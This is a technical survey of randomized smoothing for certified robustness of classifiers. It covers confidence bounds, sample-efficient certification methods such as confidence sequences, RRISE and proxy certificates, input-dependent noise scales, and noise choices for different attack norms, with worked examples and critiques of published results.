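The Clopper–Pearson bound is more conservative than necessary. With n runs, there are only n + 1 possible counts, each giving one bound. For most true scores, the chance that the bound exceeds the true score is therefore below α. That chance is zero for scores above α^(1/n), the highest possible bound. With 100 runs and α = 0.001, this applies to every score above 0.933.

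Voráček uses the unspent part of α by adding a random number. After counting k votes for the label, the program draws W uniformly between 0 and 1 and finds the smallest score p for which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) > α.

The bound equals the ordinary bound for k votes when W = 1 and for k + 1 votes when W = 0, and it lies between the two for other values of W. The failure probability is now exactly α for every true score. In the example with two runs and α = 0.05, a label with a true score of 0.5 wins both votes with probability 0.25. The bound then exceeds 0.5 if W is below 0.2, so the total failure probability is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Voráček proves that no other valid lower bound is more likely to rule out any given score below the true one.

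The change is negligible for a label with 80,000 of 100,000 votes, since one more vote would hardly move the bound. It matters when the vote is unanimous. The bound is then (α/W)^(1/n), and at 100,000 runs the size rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ if W = 0.5 and to 4.07σ if W = 0.01. Half of all unanimous inputs gain less than 0.03σ, so the drop in the certified-accuracy curve becomes less abrupt but doesn't go away.

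If W is at most α, the bound is 1 and the certified size is infinite. This happens for about one in a thousand unanimous inputs, and the guarantee still holds because α already covers that chance. Anyone who acts on individual sizes should cap them. The program must draw W only once per input, because redrawing it until the size looks good would break the guarantee.

### Bounding both top scores

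Cohen and colleagues justify the one-score formula by observing that the votes against the top label usually go to a single rival. When those votes are spread over several rivals, a separate upper bound on the runner-up's score, p_B, can certify a larger perturbation. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) had already bounded the scores of all labels jointly to certify that a label stays among the k highest. In Voráček's test on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, bounding both scores raised the average certified size from 0.50 to 0.61.

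Suppose σ = 0.5 and 100,000 runs give the top label 45,000 votes and the runner-up 20,000. CERTIFY abstains because the top label has less than half the votes. The two-score formula can still certify a radius. If each bound gets half of the allowed failure probability α, then p_A is at least 0.445 and p_B is at most 0.204, which gives a certified radius of 0.172. If the true scores were known to be exactly 0.45 and 0.20, the radius would be 0.179.

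Researchers disagree about whether half of α is enough for each bound. Delattre and colleagues call this split an error because the program identifies the runner-up label only from the votes. They divide α by the number of labels instead, and support this with a counterexample. Their objection is sound if the program also uses the same votes to choose the top label, or if the bounds for all labels must hold at once.

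If an earlier batch has fixed the top label, as in CERTIFY, an error probability of α/2 is enough for the upper bound. The true runner-up is one particular label, even if we don't know which, so the upper bound calculated from its count fails with a probability of at most α/2. The rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high. Voráček makes essentially this argument.

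The stricter split lowers the size only slightly when the number of runs is large. With 1,000 labels, the size in the example falls from 0.172 to 0.169. With the same vote shares but only 1,000 runs, it falls from about 0.11 to 0.08.

Delattre and colleagues recover part of this loss by grouping labels. A first batch of 100 runs identifies the top label and the runner-up, and all other labels go into one group. While the group has more votes than the runner-up, the program removes the label with the most votes from the group and treats it separately. Suppose the votes are 45, 20 and 15, with the other 20 scattered over many labels. The group starts with 35 votes, loses the label with 15, and stops at 20. This leaves four scores to bound, so each bound gets a quarter of α. The group's score is at least as high as that of any label in it, so an upper bound on the group's score also applies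 to each of those labels.

In the experiments, which used 10,000 runs per image, this procedure usually left three to five scores to bound. Dividing α among all the labels certified more images than the one-score formula under strong noise, which scatters the votes, but fewer under weak noise. Grouping nearly matched the better method in both cases and outperformed both methods at intermediate noise levels.

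## Can a certified size be computed with far fewer runs?

CERTIFY uses 100,000 runs on every input, even those that could be settled with a few dozen. This is most wasteful when the user only wants to know whether a prediction is robust at one threshold T. By the one-score formula, the prediction is robust at T if the top label's score is above Φ(T/σ), which is 0.691 for σ = 1 and T = 0.5. If the label wins 19 votes out of 19, its Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.695, so 19 runs are enough.

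However, a program can't check the bound as votes come in and stop once it passes 0.691, because the Clopper–Pearson bound requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance. For the same reason, the program can't add more runs if the first 100,000 are inconclusive.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives a lower and an upper bound after every run, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these bounds hold at once. The program can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

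Voráček builds confidence sequences in two ways. The simpler one divides α among a series of checks. The first check gets α/2, the second α/6 and the k-th α/(k(k+1)), and these shares add up to α. The number of runs doubles from each check to the next, starting at 1, because an old bound stays valid and is not much worse than a new one until the number of runs has doubled. The check at 1,024 runs is the 11th, so it gets α/132. With α = 0.001, this makes its margin of error about 40% wider than if it had all of α.

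The other construction uses betting. The program tests a candidate value p for the label's score by treating each noisy run as a coin toss that lands heads if the base classifier returns the label. A winning bet pays 1/p times the stake on heads and 1/(1 − p) times the stake on tails. If the true score is p, the game is fair, meaning that no strategy makes money on average, but if the true score is different, a good strategy makes the gambler's wealth grow exponentially. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and the program rules out p once the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a gambler in a fair game ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the program can stop at any time.

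After H heads in t runs, the gambler bets a fraction q = (H + ½)/(t + 1) of their current wealth on heads and the rest on tails. Without the ½ added to each count, a gambler who had seen only heads would bet everything on heads and lose it all on the first tails. Each heads multiplies the wealth by q/p, and each tails by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Since q doesn't depend on p, the program can play once and then calculate the wealth for every p. The values of p that aren't ruled out always form an interval, and its ends are the two bounds.

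For a yes-or-no decision, only one p matters:

```python
from math import log
from statistics import NormalDist

def decide(next_vote, size, sigma, alpha=0.001, limit=100_000):
    p = NormalDist().cdf(size / sigma)     # score needed for this size
    heads, log_wealth = 0, 0.0
    for t in range(limit):
        q = (heads + 0.5) / (t + 1)        # fraction bet on the label
        vote = next_vote()                 # 1 if the label wins, else 0
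        log_wealth += log(q / p) if vote else log((1 - q) / (1 - p))
        heads += vote
        if log_wealth >= log(1 / alpha):
            return heads / (t + 1) > p     # True: robust at this size
    return None                            # undecided
```

With σ = 1, a size of 0.5 and a label that wins every vote, the wealth falls to 0.72 after the first run, passes 1 on the fourth and reaches 1,000 on the 25th. A program that fixed its number of runs in advance would need 19, so being able to stop at any time requires six more runs here.

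Voráček tested both constructions on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and compared them with an earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues. That method tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 runs in turn, gives each attempt a quarter of α, and abstains if the last attempt fails. The table shows the average number of runs per decision.

| Method | Size 0.5 | Size 1.25 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horváth and colleagues | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
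| Dividing α among checks | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

All of these run counts are far below the usual 100,000, but they depend heavily on the network. When Voráček retrained the same architecture and repeated the experiment at size 0.5, betting needed 2,206 runs and the earlier method needed 4,150.

The number of runs needed also varies widely between inputs, which the averages don't show. Even with bets chosen using the true score, it would take about 33 runs to show that a score of 0.95 is above 0.691, and about 40,000 runs for a score of 0.70. If the score is exactly at the threshold, the bets have no expected gain and the test will probably never end, which is why the code has a limit.

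### Why a size needs more runs than a decision

When `decide` returns yes, the lower bound has only just passed the required score, so the program has proved robustness only slightly beyond size 0.5. A true score of 0.95 would justify a size of 1.64. To report a size close to 1.64, the program has to continue until the lower bound is close to 0.95.

Voráček counted the runs the confidence sequences needed to bring their upper and lower bounds within a set distance of each other. With betting, a gap of 0.03 took 21,000 runs on average, a gap of 0.02 took 47,000, and a gap of 0.01 took 200,000. Halving the gap takes about four times as many runs, as with the fixed-budget bounds.

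The same gap in the score can mean very different gaps in the size. Scores of 0.69 and 0.70 give sizes of 0.50σ and 0.52σ, while scores of 0.98 and 0.99 give 2.05σ and 2.33σ. It therefore makes more sense to stop the runs once the size is precise enough. With a confidence sequence, the program can calculate a size from each bound and stop when the two sizes are within, say, 5% of each other.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues had already proposed a separate budget of runs for each input. Their method estimates the score from a small first batch, then chooses the size of the second batch to keep the loss in certified size below a limit. That limit is only approximate, but the certificate can still use an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound as long as the second batch consists of fresh runs, because the method fixes their number before counting any of their votes.

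Another option is to give every input a small budget and accept smaller sizes. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, calculated what this costs. They had self-driving cars in mind, where engineers might have to certify a large sample of road scenes again after every software update. With n runs, the certified size is on average about

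σΦ⁻¹(p_A − z · √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)),

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. For a label with a true score of 0.9, this gives 1.27σ with 100,000 runs, 1.23σ with 10,000, 1.13σ with 1,000 and 0.87σ with 100. Seferis and colleagues put the usual loss at about 20% for 10 to 100 times fewer runs. The failure probability stays the same, so the "100×" in their title buys a smaller size at the same confidence.

Their formula for predicting certified size also gives a stopping rule. A program can use the size certified so far to estimate p_A, and then estimate the size that unlimited runs would certify. If that is below the required size, it can stop. The formula shouldn't replace the Clopper–Pearson bound in the certificate, because its normal approximation fails for scores near 1. For a score of 0.99 and 100 runs, it predicts 1.74σ, but 99 votes out of 100 certify only 1.35σ.

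### RRISE: predicting the votes

All the methods so far run the base classifier on noisy copies of each new input. A second network, called a surrogate, could instead learn to predict the votes from the clean input in a single run. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained such a surrogate in 2024, but their method did not prevent it from overestimating the top score, which would make the certified size too large. *RRISE* adds a correction for this overestimation.

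Training starts with the slow method, which runs the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and records the share of votes for each label. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and training adjusts only its last layer until its output on the clean image approximates those shares.

The correction uses a separate calibration set. For each calibration input, the program takes the surrogate's predicted score q_A for its top label and subtracts a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on that label's true share of the votes. The difference shows how far the surrogate may have overestimated. The program sorts these differences and picks one high in the list as the offset δ, which has nothing to do with the privacy parameter. With M calibration inputs and an allowed failure rate of γ for this step, it picks the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. The certified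 size of a new input is then

σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

With σ = 0.25, a predicted score of 0.9 and an offset of 0.05, this gives 0.26 instead of 0.32. If q_A − δ is one half or less, there is no certified size. Because the offset is the same for every input, an offset of 0.05 also limits every certified size to at most 1.64σ, however confident the surrogate is.

A positive size also means that the lower bound for the surrogate's label is above half the votes, so the smoothed classifier must predict the same label. Like the size, this conclusion is subject to the failure rate.

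On four image datasets, the share of test images with a correct label and a positive certified size was at most 0.84 percentage points below the share that sampling with 10,000 runs achieved:

| Dataset | Sampling | RRISE |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues' training method reached only 17.76% on CIFAR-100, even with RRISE's correction added.

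The guarantee in both columns is very weak because it allows a failure probability of 25%, instead of the usual 0.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, that allows failures on a quarter of all images, nearly as many as RRISE both certified and labelled correctly. Stricter levels are possible, but they need more calibration inputs and increase the offset, which shrinks the certified sizes. To match the usual 0.1%, split equally between the Clopper–Pearson bounds and the offset, RRISE would need at least 1,999 calibration inputs. With exactly that many, the offset would be the largest overestimate among them.

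RRISE reduces the total number of runs only after many queries, because it must first be trained. For CIFAR-10, training takes 10,000 runs on each of 50,000 images, or 500 million runs. Each later query saves 9,999 runs, so it takes about 50,000 queries to offset the training. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many training images, so it takes about 100,000. A new base classifier or noise scale requires new training.

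*RRISE* reports break-even points of 165,000 to 425,000 queries against methods that adapt the number of runs to the input. But its own formula, which divides the training compute by the runs saved per query, gives roughly 67,000 to 180,000. One of the adaptive methods stops early and then applies an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, a mistake that confidence sequences avoid.

### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: calculating the votes

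*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (LBS) trains no surrogate. It approximates the effect of the noise by calculation:

1. Run the network once on the clean input, and calculate how fast the features before its last layer change with each pixel.
2. Treat the network as linear around the input, and treat the last layer's weights as slightly uncertain. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian outputs, with a mean and covariance that a formula gives.
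3. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of scores that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted label has the highest score, and put the Clopper–Pearson lower bound into the one-score formula.

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution is much faster than running a network. LBS took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 for sampling. With a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4, it took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

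The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the chance error in the last step. More draws bring the estimate closer to the Dirichlet distribution's value, which may differ from the network's. The paper proves that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the Gaussian when the outputs vary little. That proof doesn't cover the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes to the input, whereas noise with σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28.

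The paper's results suggest that the approximation fails badly. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, sampling found that 8.4% of test images had a correct label and a positive certified size, while LBS gave 85.4%. At size 0.5, the figures were 0.8% and 81.1%. If the correct label had more than half the votes on 85.4% of the images, 100,000 runs would have confirmed nearly all of them. Assuming both results describe the same network, the LBS lower bound is therefore false on about three-quarters of the images.

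Noise training raised the sampling result at size 0.5 from 0.8% to 41.4% but slightly lowered the LBS results. A method that measured the smoothed classifier should have improved too, so the sizes from LBS are estimates, like CLEVER scores, and can exceed the true robust distance. The paper instead interprets these figures as evidence that LBS gives strong certificates without noise training.

### Proxy certificates: predicting the decision

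*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) returns to the yes-or-no question at a size r chosen in advance. Its method first picks a label by a vote over 50 noisy runs. It then runs the base classifier on one more noisy copy and approves the prediction if the label's score on that copy is above a cutoff. This last step, the proxy, replaces the 1,950 runs that the paper's full certificate would use.

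The program sets the cutoff using 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs, applying the full certificate once to each. Only inputs that the program fails to certify can be falsely approved, so it picks the lowest cutoff at which the proxy rarely approves any of them.

False approvals must stay rare even when the input is attacked. Approval depends on a noisy copy of the input, so by the limit behind the exact formula, an attack of size r can raise the probability of approval from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). To keep the false approval rate below α under attack, the program keeps it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ) on clean inputs. With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this stricter threshold is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.41% for r = 0.5.

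The calculation also adds one imaginary false approval to allow for the new input. With 500 calibration inputs, the proxy may therefore approve up to 12 uncertified inputs for r = 0.14, but only one for r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 the limit is 0.08%, which the imaginary approval alone exceeds, so the proxy can't approve any inputs. A version with up to 20,000 noisy runs per calibration input can still work at r = 0.75.

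On ImageNet with r = 0.14, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images with 2,000 runs each, and the proxy approved 56.1% with 51 runs each. At r = 0.5, the full certificate approved 54.7% and the proxy 29.0%. A program can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At r = 0.14, this approved 72.4% of images and took an average of 829 runs per image. The extra 2.3 percentage points come from images that the proxy approved and the full certificate did not.

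The 5% limit caps false approvals as a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so it is weak when approvals are rare. In a test on news articles, where the attacker may insert words or word fragments, the proxy approved 4.5% of articles at five insertions. False approvals made up 3.3% of all articles, so the full certificate did not support about three-quarters of the approvals. Those articles may not have a successful attack, but one has not been ruled out.

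### Guarantees on average and guarantees for each input

CERTIFY and confidence sequences can fail only because of the random noise, so their bound on the failure probability holds for any input. RRISE and proxy certificates limit only the average failure rate over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set. This marginal guarantee can hold even if the method fails on every input of one kind. If stop signs with stickers make up 1% of a car's images and the surrogate overestimates the score on all of them, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point.

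An attacker can look for inputs whose certified size RRISE overestimates. RRISE's surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so a small perturbation may raise its predicted score without raising the true one. Running the surrogate again gives the same wrong size. RRISE's guarantee doesn't cover the perturbed image, because the attacker chose that image and the calibration set contains none like it. *RRISE* acknowledges that the guarantee requires new inputs to resemble the calibration set, and suggests monitoring the system or recalibrating it when the inputs change. That helps with a gradual change, such as a new camera, but not with an attacker who picks each input.

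Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with part of this problem. Their guarantee covers perturbed inputs if the original input came from the same source as the calibration set and the attacker can't see the noise in advance. When they tested their method against an attack designed to break smoothing, the rate of false approvals stayed below the limit. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also chooses the original image or always picks from a rare class, and warn that the failure rate within small classes can exceed α. They suggest recalibrating on a few recent inputs if the source changes.

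Even for inputs from the right source, the limit on the false-approval rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can exceed it. In one ImageNet test with a vision transformer, the rate was 5.8% against a limit of 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend their method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs should go through full certification.

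A prediction can also save runs without weakening the guarantee for each input, if the program uses it only to choose the number of fresh runs. A surrogate could set that number instead of Chen and colleagues' first batch. A separate small batch would still pick the label, and the votes from the fresh runs would determine the size. A wrong prediction would then waste runs or give a smaller size, but it couldn't make the certificate false.

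## How do the choice of noise and the measure of attack change the size?

A larger noise scale σ increases the certified size at fixed scores but also lowers those scores. Lecuyer and colleagues measured how much the noise reduces accuracy by building PixelDP networks for increasingly large attacks. Each σ in the table is about 2.54 times the construction bound, and the other rows give accuracy without an attack.

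| | No noise | Bound 0.03 | Bound 0.1 | Bound 0.3 | Bound 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 2.54 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 93.3% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | 77.5% | – | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |

The digits hardly suffer until σ reaches 2.54, where the network does no better than guessing. The photographs lose accuracy steadily.

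The best σ therefore depends on the attack size of interest. Among Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers, σ = 0.25 gave the highest certified accuracy at size 0.5 (49%), σ = 0.5 at size 1.0 (37%), and σ = 1 at size 3.0 (12%). Without an attack, these three classifiers were right on 67%, 57% and 44% of images, so raising σ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy by 23 percentage points.

### The best noise scale for one input

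The best σ also differs between inputs. Suppose a two-label base classifier returns label A inside a flat band and label B outside it, and the input lies at distance w from both edges of the band. Label A's share of the votes is then 2Φ(w/σ) − 1. The table gives label A's certified size for a narrow and a wide band, using the true scores but capping each size at 3.81σ, the largest that 100,000 runs can certify.

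| σ | Narrow band (w = 1) | Wide band (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 2.78 |
| 2 | none | 2.22 |

Of these values, σ = 0.25 gives the largest certified size for the input in the narrow band, and σ = 1 gives the largest for the input in the wide band. The sampling ceiling limits the size when σ is below the best value, and the falling score limits it when σ is above. For the input in the wide band, a classifier that uses σ = 0.25 everywhere certifies only a third of the size it could with σ = 1.

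At σ = 2, only 38% of the noisy copies stay inside the narrow band, so the smoothed classifier returns B even at the band's centre. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) discusses this shrinking of bounded regions, which Mohapatra and colleagues had reported earlier. Classes with compact regions lose more accuracy than others, which can make the classifier unfair to them.

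### Why σ cannot simply follow the input

The proof of the certified size assumes that the classifier uses the same σ on the original and attacked inputs. Searching for the best σ at each input can break this assumption, because the search may choose a different σ for the attacked input.

Suppose a program tries σ = 0.25 and σ = 2 on every input and keeps the result with the larger certified size. At the centre of the narrow band, σ = 0.25 gives label A with a certified size of 0.95 and σ = 2 gives label B with 0.60, so the program reports A with a size of 0.95. If an attacker moves the input by 0.5 towards one edge, σ = 0.25 gives A with only 0.50 and σ = 2 gives B with 0.65, so the program returns B. The reported size of 0.95 was therefore false for this program, although it would have been correct for a classifier that used σ = 0.25 everywhere.

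In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for σ by gradient ascent, adjusting it in small steps to increase the certified size. The search lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.368 for one example image and raised it from 0.25 to 0.423 for another. With base classifiers trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, certified accuracy at size 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet. Using the search during training as well raised accuracy to 50.4% on CIFAR-10 and 58.4% on ImageNet.

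Alfarra and colleagues added a memory to make these sizes valid. According to Súkeník and colleagues, it came only in a later version of the paper. The program stores every input it has certified, with its label and certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region with a different label, the program gives it the stored label. If the new input lies outside that region but its own region overlaps it, the program trims the new region.

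The memory prevents contradictions, but it makes the answers depend on the order of the queries. An attacker usually submits only the perturbed image. If the program has not already processed the original, it has no stored region to enforce, and the perturbed image gets whatever label its own σ produces. Alfarra and colleagues never found conflicting regions in their experiments, but this is weak evidence, because separate test photographs usually lie much farther apart than the certified sizes, while an attacked image is deliberately close to its original.

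For most inputs, the certified attack size rises to a single peak and then falls as σ grows, as it does in the table above. *Towards Large Certified Radius in Randomized Smoothing using Quasiconcave Optimization* (Kung and Chen, 2023) uses this to find the best σ with little extra computation, but the ordinary proof still applies only if the attacked input gets the same σ.

### How little σ may vary

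Súkeník and colleagues asked what can be proved if the noise scale is σ₀ at the original input and σ₁ at the attacked input. The worst-case base classifier then assigns the winning label to a ball or to everything outside a ball, so its boundary is no longer flat. The permitted difference between σ₀ and σ₁ shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

The reason is that high-dimensional Gaussian noise has an almost constant length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and noise with σ = 0.5 is longer than about 26.6 on 99.9% of draws. A base classifier could return A on every noisy copy farther than 26.6 from the input and B on every closer one. With σ = 0.5, A gets 99.9% of the votes. With σ = 0.47, most of the noise is shorter than 26.6, so A gets about 4% and the label changes to B, even though the image is the same.

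With p_A = 0.999, no attacked input can be certified if its σ is below 90.8% of the original input's on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 or 99.4% on ImageNet. These limits apply even to an attack of size zero, and larger attacks require the two σ values to be closer.

Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within these limits. It sets σ based on the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, and lets σ change by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. At the 1% rate, a CIFAR-10 image whose neighbours are 10 units away gets 5% more noise than one whose neighbours are 5 units away. The method did better than constant σ when the noise was weak (0.12 or 0.25), mainly by making the drop at the sampling ceiling less sudden, but was generally worse at 0.5. Accuracy without an attack did not change significantly, and numerical problems kept the method from working on ImageNet.

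### Certifying the choice of σ

These limits matter only if σ differs between the original and the attacked input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoid them by proving that σ stays the same throughout the certified region. They train a second smoothed classifier whose labels are noise scales, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Certification then takes three steps:

1. Run CERTIFY on the second classifier. This gives a noise scale and a distance within which the choice cannot change.
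2. Run CERTIFY on the main classifier with that noise scale. This gives a label and an ordinary certified size.
3. Report the smaller of the two distances.

Each run of CERTIFY gets half of the failure probability, and the program reports the smaller of the two certified sizes. Suppose the second classifier uses noise of scale 1 and picks σ = 0.5 with a lower bound of 0.99 on its score. This choice is certified to stay the same for perturbations up to size 2.33. If the main classifier's label has a lower bound of 0.95, the label is certified up to 0.82, so the program reports 0.82. If the lower bound for the choice of σ were only 0.70, the choice would be certified only up to 0.52, and the program would report 0.52.

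Within the reported distance, the system behaves exactly like a classifier with constant σ, so the ordinary theorem applies. The system needs no memory, and the order of the queries doesn't matter.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 runs. Multiscale is an earlier method by Jeong and Shin that picks the largest noise scale at which it can certify the input. All five rows use a denoiser, a network that removes noise before classification. The constant-σ rows use it without further training, while the other two include fine-tuning.

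| Method | Size 0 | Size 0.5 | Size 0.75 | Size 1.25 | Size 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Constant σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Dual smoothing beats constant σ = 1 at every size and Multiscale at every size except 0. But constant σ = 0.5 is better at the first four sizes, even without fine-tuning. The main benefit of dual smoothing is that a single classifier can certify large sizes without losing as much accuracy at small ones. On ImageNet, dual smoothing did worse at size 2.0, with 17.0% against 24.0% for constant σ = 1 and 25.2% for Multiscale. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with dual smoothing, compared with 14.1 for ordinary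 smoothing.

### Adapting to a noisy copy

A system can also adapt something other than σ. In the method of Lyu and colleagues, a first step uses one noisy copy of the input to choose how a second step processes another. An attacker can influence this choice only through the noisy copy, so the proof covers the choice too.

The proof uses a composition rule from Gaussian differential privacy. If the steps use noise scales σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the exact formula holds for the whole system with

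σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …).

A designer who wants a total σ of 0.5 can use σ₁ = 1 in the first step, which leaves σ₂ = 0.577 for the second. The second step's noisy copy of the input is a little noisier than the one in ordinary smoothing, but the final classifier can use the copies from both steps. If the first step made no decisions, a weighted average of the two copies would have noise of 0.5, so adaptation itself does not reduce the certified size.

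*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. The method starts from pure noise and nudges the emerging image towards the input at each step. Each nudge reveals something about the input and uses up part of a fixed noise budget for every pixel. Once the budget is used up, the model can no longer access the input. The noise at each step may depend on earlier results, as long as the total stays within the budget.

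The ImageNet results cover 250 images and give certified accuracy only at size 0, which is the share of images labelled correctly with a certified size above zero. At σ = 1, single-step denoising did best, with 62.0% against 61.2% for the best version of the new method. At σ = 1.5 and 2, the new method reached 46.8% and 32.0%, while single-step denoising reached 38.4% and 26.8%. But DensePure, an earlier method that denoises in several steps without guidance, reached 45.6% and 31.2% with the same number of votes, so guidance added three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.

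The printed algorithm also doesn't match its proof. The proof requires a budget of 1/σ² for each pixel, but the algorithm starts with 1/σ. The two are equal at σ = 1, but the printed budget is 1.5 times what the proof allows at σ = 1.5 and twice what it allows at σ = 2. The results still hold if this is only a misprint, but if the program used the printed values, the method had less noise at the same two settings where it did better.

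### Noise for the 1-norm

All the sizes so far in this section are Euclidean. For attacks measured in the 1-norm, PixelDP adds Laplace noise and gets a size proportional to ln(p_A/p_B). Gaussian noise also works, because the 2-norm of a change is never larger than its 1-norm, so a Euclidean size R is also valid for the 1-norm. With Gaussian noise, R is also the largest 1-norm size that can be certified from the scores, because a change to a single entry has the same size in both norms.

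Uniform noise gives an even simpler formula. If the noise on each entry is uniform between −λ and λ, the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. An attack shifts the cube. Shifting it by δᵢ along one axis moves a share |δᵢ|/2λ of the cube outside its old position, so an attack with a 1-norm of L moves at most L/2λ of it outside. The top label can lose at most that share of the votes, and the runner-up can gain at most that share. The label is therefore safe for every L below

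λ(p_A − p_B).

Alfarra and colleagues take this formula from Yang and colleagues (2020) and describe it as the tightest for the 1-norm. The table compares the three kinds of noise at a standard deviation of 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 0.866 for uniform noise and a scale of 0.354 for Laplace noise.

| p_A | p_B | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace (PixelDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
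| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.81 |

Uniform noise gives the largest certified size at moderate scores, but that size can never exceed λ, however confident the prediction. A real base classifier would get different scores under each kind of noise, so the table can't show which noise is best for a given network.

The best λ, like the best σ, varies between inputs. When Alfarra and colleagues chose λ for each input, again with a memory, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a 1-norm size of 0.5 rose from 75% to 82%.

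### Noise for the number of changed entries

If an attacker can completely change a few entries, the defense calls for a different kind of noise. The noise can hide each entry with probability β, for example by replacing a word with a blank. If an attacker changes k entries, the noise hides all of them with probability β^k, and the base classifier then receives the same input as it would without the attack. No label's score can therefore change by more than 1 − β^k.

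With β = 0.9 and a top score of 0.8, changing three entries lowers that score by at most 0.271, to 0.529. Changing four could lower it to 0.456, which is below one half. The one-score certificate is therefore three entries, whether the input has 100 entries or 100,000. The drawback is that the base classifier must classify from only a tenth of the input.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, consider attacks that append tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Against these attacks, the bound from hiding tokens weakens exponentially with each added token, so their method replaces tokens with random ones. The worst base classifier again misclassifies first the outputs that the attack makes relatively more likely, and last those it makes less likely. With discrete noise, however,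 many outputs have the same ratio of probabilities with and without the attack. The calculation has to handle these outputs as a block and may need to take a fraction of the last block, which rules out a simple formula like the one for Gaussian noise.

### The largest single change

An attacker limited to ε in the ∞-norm may change each of an input's d entries by up to ε, so the Euclidean length of the change can reach ε√d. Dividing a Euclidean size by √d therefore converts it to the ∞-norm. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 entries, so √d is about 55.4 and a Euclidean size of 0.5 becomes 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388 and the same size becomes 0.33 of a step.

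Uniform noise in a cube does much worse, even though its shape matches the ∞-norm. If every entry shifts by one step ε, only a share (1 − ε/2λ)^d of the cube still overlaps its old position. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.866, that share is about 0.1%, which is too little to certify anything.

Lyu and colleagues report that Blum and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues proved that the loss by a factor of √d is unavoidable for a large family of noise distributions. The noise must therefore grow with the dimension. To certify a change of eight steps on every entry of a 224-by-224 image, Gaussian noise has to cover a Euclidean distance of 12.2. Even with a top score of 0.99, this requires σ = 5.2, more than five times the full range of a pixel.

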